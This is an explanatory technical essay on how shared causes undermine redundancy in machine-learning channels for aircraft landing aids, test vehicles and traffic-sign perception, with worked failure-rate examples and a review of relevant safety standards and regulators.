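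Every kind of sensor has its own weaknesses. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén propose a landing aid for pilots in poor visibility. They note that infrared cameras may not detect LED runway lamps, and that millimeter-wave radar can show obstacles that are not there. Their design therefore sends data from separate sensors of different kinds to networks that detect lights, surfaces and markers. A comparator then checks the detections against stored information about the airport.

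Suppose glare affects 1% of inputs and makes a camera network fail half the time. Radar clutter, which occurs independently of glare, also affects 1% and makes a radar network fail half the time. Heavy rain affects 0.1% and makes either network fail half the time. If the networks fail independently within each condition, two camera networks would both fail on about 2,750 inputs per million. A camera network and a radar network would both fail on about 275, of which rain causes 250. Using radar for the second network removes nearly all the joint failures due to glare but none of those due to rain, and adding a third sensor that also fails in rain would help little.

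Separate sensors may also share a power supply and a clock. If a timing fault makes every estimate 0.3 seconds old, an aircraft approaching at 70 m/s is 21 m closer to the runway than each channel indicates. With the usual 10 m of scatter, each channel would then overestimate the distance by more than the 30 m tolerance on about 18% of inputs. The program that combines the estimates is another common cause of failure, because a fault there can make the result wrong even when every channel is right.

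### Separately collected and labeled data

A second data set can remove gaps in coverage and errors in the recorded answers, but only if the developer collects it differently. It should come from other airports and seasons, with a different reference instrument, different annotators and different processing software.

Using different architectures does not replace using different sensors, physics and data. In *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*, Filipiuk and Singh paired six image classifiers of three architectural types. Pairing a convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, gave the most accurate results on degraded images. Transformers performed better on heavily blurred images, for example, so mixing types can protect against some kinds of image damage. But all six models had learned from the same large collection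 of images before fine-tuning, and any mistake they all learned from it would remain.

Using separate data also does not remove errors in a specification that the models share. On some runways the pavement begins several hundred meters before the threshold, the point from which aircraft may land. Suppose the specified output is "distance to the runway" and two teams, each with its own data, both measure to the start of the pavement. If the threshold is 300 m further on, both models' distances will be 300 m too short.

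Checking one data set independently may take less work than collecting two. Cima and colleagues describe a development process, called W-shaped after its diagram, that adds steps for managing data and training to the usual stages of design and testing. In one of these steps, developers independently verify that the data are complete and representative enough for the requirements. A checker with a second rangefinder could find a 25 m offset from a few hundred measurements, whereas a second channel would need a whole training set of its own.

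### A physics-based estimator beside a learned one

A formula derived from physics does not depend on which examples a developer collected, so it removes gaps in the training data as a common cause. For example, an aircraft that touches down at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At 70 m/s and 2.5 m/s², this is 980 m. The formula is cruder than a network that has learned the effects of tires, brakes and slope, but an engineer can inspect it and state when its assumptions hold.

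The two estimators may still share inputs. If both receive a report that the runway is dry when it is wet, and the real deceleration is only 2.0 m/s², the aircraft needs 1,225 m. The formula underestimates this by 245 m, and the network will probably make a similar error. If so, the two estimates will agree closely and a comparator will not detect the problem.

The origin of the training data matters too. The Airbus network for braking distance, for example, learned from the outputs of a physics model. Running that physics model beside the network would reveal where the network approximates it badly, but would not reveal faults in the physics model itself, because the training data would contain the same faults. To check the physics as well, the developer would need measurements from real landings or a model that someone else derived separately.

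### Checkers and fallbacks

A checker tests whether an estimate, or the action based on it, stays within limits, without estimating the quantity itself. If the limits are exceeded, it hands control to something simpler. On an approach at 70 m/s, with 30 estimates a second, the distance to the runway should fall by about 2.3 m between estimates. A checker given the aircraft's speed can therefore reject a sudden change of 184 m without a second model.

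Such a program can be short enough to verify thoroughly, and in the best case it might serve as the possibly perfect channel in Littlewood and Rushby's argument. Bloomfield and colleagues consider some form of trusted checker essential for a high level of safety. A checker has no training data, so it removes the common causes of failure that come from learning. It cannot detect errors that stay within its limits, such as every estimate being 60 m too long, because the estimates still fall by 2.3 m each time. The checker also depends on the measured speed, the clock and the correctness of its requirements.

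The fallback must also work in the conditions that trigger it. Fog that hides the runway from a camera also hides it from the pilot, so handing over to the pilot's eyesight protects against a fault in the network but not against fog. Abandoning the landing is a better fallback in fog, if the aircraft is still high enough. If detection and handover take two seconds, the aircraft flies another 140 m in that time.

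### Listing what the channels share

Engineers analyze dependence by listing, for every pair of channels, everything that could affect both. If three runway models all used the same camera, training set and chip, almost every row of the list would have an entry. A designer might therefore keep one camera network, replace the second with a radar network, and the third with a calculation based on a satellite receiver and the runway's stored coordinates. The table shows what these three channels might still share if both networks were trained on data from the same flights.

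| Element | Camera and radar | Camera and satellite | Radar and satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor in operation | Separate | Separate | Separate |
| Flights that supplied training data | Shared | Separate | Separate |
| Satellite positioning | Shared through recorded distances | Shared | Shared |
| Stored runway coordinates | Shared through recorded distances | Shared | Shared |
| Definition of the runway's start | Shared | Shared | Shared |
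| Weather | Heavy rain affects both | Separate | Separate |
| Clock | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Processor | Same chip | Separate | Separate |
| Program that combines estimates | Shared | Shared | Shared |

The rows for satellite positioning and runway coordinates are easy to overlook because the two networks do not use a satellite receiver in operation, but the developer used one to calculate their training distances. Suppose the receiver's antenna is 15 m behind the camera and nobody corrected for this. Every recorded distance is then 15 m too long, both networks learn the offset, and the satellite channel makes the same error in flight. All three channels agree, although the shared error uses up half of the 30 m tolerance. Measuring the radar network's training distances with a laser rangefinder would remove that network's dependence on the satellite receiver.

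The list should also include the hardware that runs the models. Forsberg and colleagues warn that merging functions onto one or a few chips can complicate the analysis of shared faults, although different computing cores on a chip may help detect design errors. Some accelerator chips save power by allowing small arithmetic errors. Developers also usually shrink a trained network to fit the aircraft's computer. If every channel's network is converted with the same software, a fault in that software can alter all of them after the original networks have been tested.

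He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, use such a list to count the fewest underlying faults that could decide a vote by reaching enough of the voters. Their voters are AI agents deciding whether to approve an action. If three of five votes are enough and three agents read the same outdated data feed, the count is one, even if each agent uses a different language model. The count also depends on how far back the list goes. Two agents that query separate services appear to need two faults, but one is enough if both services read the same database. He and Yu prove that finding more shared causes can never raise the count, and neither can adding voters without requiring more votes.

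Any two channels can decide the median of three runway estimates, so the original camera design has a count of one. The mixed design also has a count of one because the clock reaches all three channels, and the count would stay at one until no two channels shared anything. The test is therefore strict, but it is also crude because it gives a rare chip defect the same importance as snow. A fault that reaches a channel also may not push its error beyond the tolerance. After listing the shared causes, the engineer still has to estimate how often each one occurs and how large an error it produces.

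### A vehicle that measures distance in two ways

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a test vehicle that measures distance in two ways. The vehicle is a modified Yamaha golf cart with obstacle detection and adaptive cruise control, intended as a taxi on private property. One channel measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with lidar, which times reflected laser light. The other uses a stereo camera, which compares images from two lenses.

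A majority vote cannot settle a disagreement between only two distances. The designers therefore trusted the lidar more, as long as the object detector had found a vehicle, and used the stereo camera to check it. The detector provides another check, because the distance channels should return a plausible value if it finds an object and no value if it does not.

Bloomfield and colleagues write that the arrangement of lidar and stereo camera is weakened only if the lidar is sometimes wrong when the camera is right. This is true if the vehicle always follows the lidar. If the vehicle instead slows down whenever the two disagree, the camera helps on those inputs, and the dangerous inputs are those where both sensors are wrong by similar amounts. Under either policy, judging the arrangement would take the detailed analysis of failure correlation that they call for.

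They also tested a different use of several models on a small radio-controlled car. One network decided whether the car was on a straight or a corner, and then one of two specialized networks predicted the steering angle. In offline tests, this design performed significantly better than a single model, but the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist. It divides the work between models without adding redundancy, since only one network predicts each angle and nothing checks it.

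### Restoring damaged models during operation

A running system can also lose its redundancy if hardware faults or attacks damage one model after another. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues studied a system with three networks and a voter in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025). The system restores a network by reloading it from protected memory as soon as it detects that the network has stopped responding. A damaged network that still responds is harder to recognize, so the system also reloads one network at regular intervals, whether or not it seems faulty.

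Wen and colleagues first trained three classifiers on photographs of traffic signs. The networks classified 92–96% of images correctly, and random changes to their internal weights reduced this to 75–77%. When two networks were compared, the more accurate one also failed on an average of 44% of the images that the less accurate one got wrong.

They then calculated how often a system would avoid a wrong output in the long run. They assumed that a network takes about 25 minutes on average to become damaged and another 25 to stop responding, that reloading takes half a second, and that periodic reloading happens every five minutes.

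| Number of networks | Without periodic reloading | With periodic reloading |
|---|---|---|
| One | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Three | 90.3% | 95.3% |

The two-network system did better than the three-network system because it gives no output when its networks disagree, and the calculation does not count a missing output as an error. This advantage is real only if the vehicle can safely do without an estimate.

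The figures for three networks appear too high. One formula contains a misplaced factor, so three damaged networks score higher (92.7%) than two damaged networks and one undamaged network (81.6%). The formula that the paper quotes earlier for three similar networks gives about 86% instead of the table's 90.3%, barely above the figure for one network. The figure with periodic reloading would also fall below 95%. Reloading still helps, but the benefit of a third network is much smaller than in the table.

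The second experiment used a driving simulator and three sizes of one object detector. Wen and colleagues ran eight routes five times each, with drives of about 30 seconds. To make faults appear in that time, they set the average time before damage to 8 seconds. Without periodic reloading, the car collided in 33 of 40 drives. With reloading every 3 seconds, it never collided. On one route they also tried longer intervals, and the car collided in one of five drives at 5 seconds, two at 7 seconds and three at 9 seconds.

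This is good evidence that reloading repairs damaged networks, at least when the damage is random changes to weights. It provides little evidence about whether three networks are better than one, because the driving tests did not include a single network with the same reloading. The simulations also damage networks one at a time and assume that the voter never fails. When the detectors do not agree, the car keeps its current speed and steering, which may be dangerous if an obstacle is ahead.

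Reloading protects against faults that arise in operation, but it does not remove mistakes that the networks learned in training. If all three networks fail on snow because their training data contain none, the copies in protected memory fail on snow too. Reloading therefore supplements different sensors and data rather than replacing them.

### What standards and regulators require

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) is the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles. It requires developers who rely on two elements being independent to analyze dependent failures, meaning failures with a common cause and failures that spread from one element to the other. The analysis typically starts with shared inputs, shared resources and identical components. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. A gap in training data fits better under ISO 21448, which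 covers systems that work as designed but encounter situations they cannot handle.

Aviation has established methods for analyzing common causes, but its rules for learned components are unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a rulemaking task for AI, and its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, link the work to the EU's AI Act. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and in September 2026 was still preparing a second, with requirements for particular areas of aviation. EASA has also opened a consultation on the third issue of its technical guidance on AI, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

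An industry standard for developing and certifying learned aircraft systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, was also still a draft in August 2025. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation authority, gave a publication target of June 2026. One undated EUROCAE listing describes the document as a draft and gives the same target, but another gives December 2026. The standard may therefore still be unpublished.

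No final aviation rule yet specifies how different two learned channels must be. Dalla Corte gives redundancy and runtime monitors as examples of essential safety elements, but finds it unclear which methods are both practical and strict enough for certification.

Since 1993, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has required applicants to assess whether a common-cause failure could disable redundant digital safety systems and, if so, to provide a different means of performing the safety function. Since 2023, it has also allowed applicants to justify other measures with a risk assessment. These rules concern digital systems in general, but designers of an ensemble can usefully ask what would protect the plant or vehicle if every network failed at once.

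The National Academies cite using radar and lidar alongside cameras as an example of how designers can reach a risk target, but do not expect better components to be enough. They argue that safety-critical systems must make decisions even when they are substantially uncertain about what their sensors show. For instance, a car that meets an unfamiliar object should slow down and leave more space. The committee also reports that many current safety standards do not directly consider machine learning and that some forbid certain uses of it. Its most important finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers need to reconcile their different methods, standards and cultures. Engineers designed redundancy analysis for circuits and conventional software, so someone has to add knowledge of training data to it.

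### The cost of redundancy compared with a better model

Money spent on a second channel could instead improve the first. Suppose each channel fails on 1 input in 10,000. If the system stops safely whenever the two disagree, it can miss only failures that both share. With a failure correlation of r, these occur on about r inputs in 10,000. If the same money would make the first channel fail k times less often, adding the second is better only if r is less than about 1/k.

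For example, a failure correlation of 0.6, similar to that of classifiers trained on separate halves of a data set, leaves up to 0.6 failures per 10,000 inputs. A better model that halves the failure rate leaves 0.5, so it is at least as good and never has to stop because of a disagreement. A radar channel with a failure correlation of 0.05 leaves only 0.05 failures per 10,000 inputs. A single model would need a twentyfold improvement to match that. If we assume that the failure rate falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of training data, this would take 400 times as much data.

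The radar channel has a less obvious drawback, which is that channels with more independent errors disagree more often in normal operation. In the earlier example, two camera networks with an error correlation of 0.6 differed by more than 30 m on 0.08% of inputs. If the radar's errors have a standard deviation of 15 m and are unrelated to the camera's 10 m errors, the two differ by more than 30 m on almost 10% of inputs. To restore the original false alarm rate, the designer would have to double the threshold to about 60 m, which would let larger real errors go undetected. A more accurate radar, or an alarm that combines several estimates, would reduce the problem but cost more.

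Three separate networks need about three times the computation of one. They could share their early layers, but then a fault in those layers would affect them all. Sensors need calibration and spare parts, and every extra channel adds complexity and gives attackers another way in. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that retraining can improve a network's average performance while introducing new failures. Developers should therefore measure joint failures again after each update, especially if they retrain several networks on the same new data. Wen and colleagues did not assess cost, energy use or computing load, although one of the three networks in their system with a 3-second interval is out of service about a sixth of the time.

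The best use of the money depends on which common cause of failure matters most. If the camera network fails on snow because it was trained on too few images of it, collecting more is probably cheaper than adding a radar, and it reduces the failures, whereas a radar would only help detect them. More images do not help when fog hides the runway, because the camera no longer receives the information it needs. In that case the designer needs a sensor that works in fog or a rule that forbids the landing.
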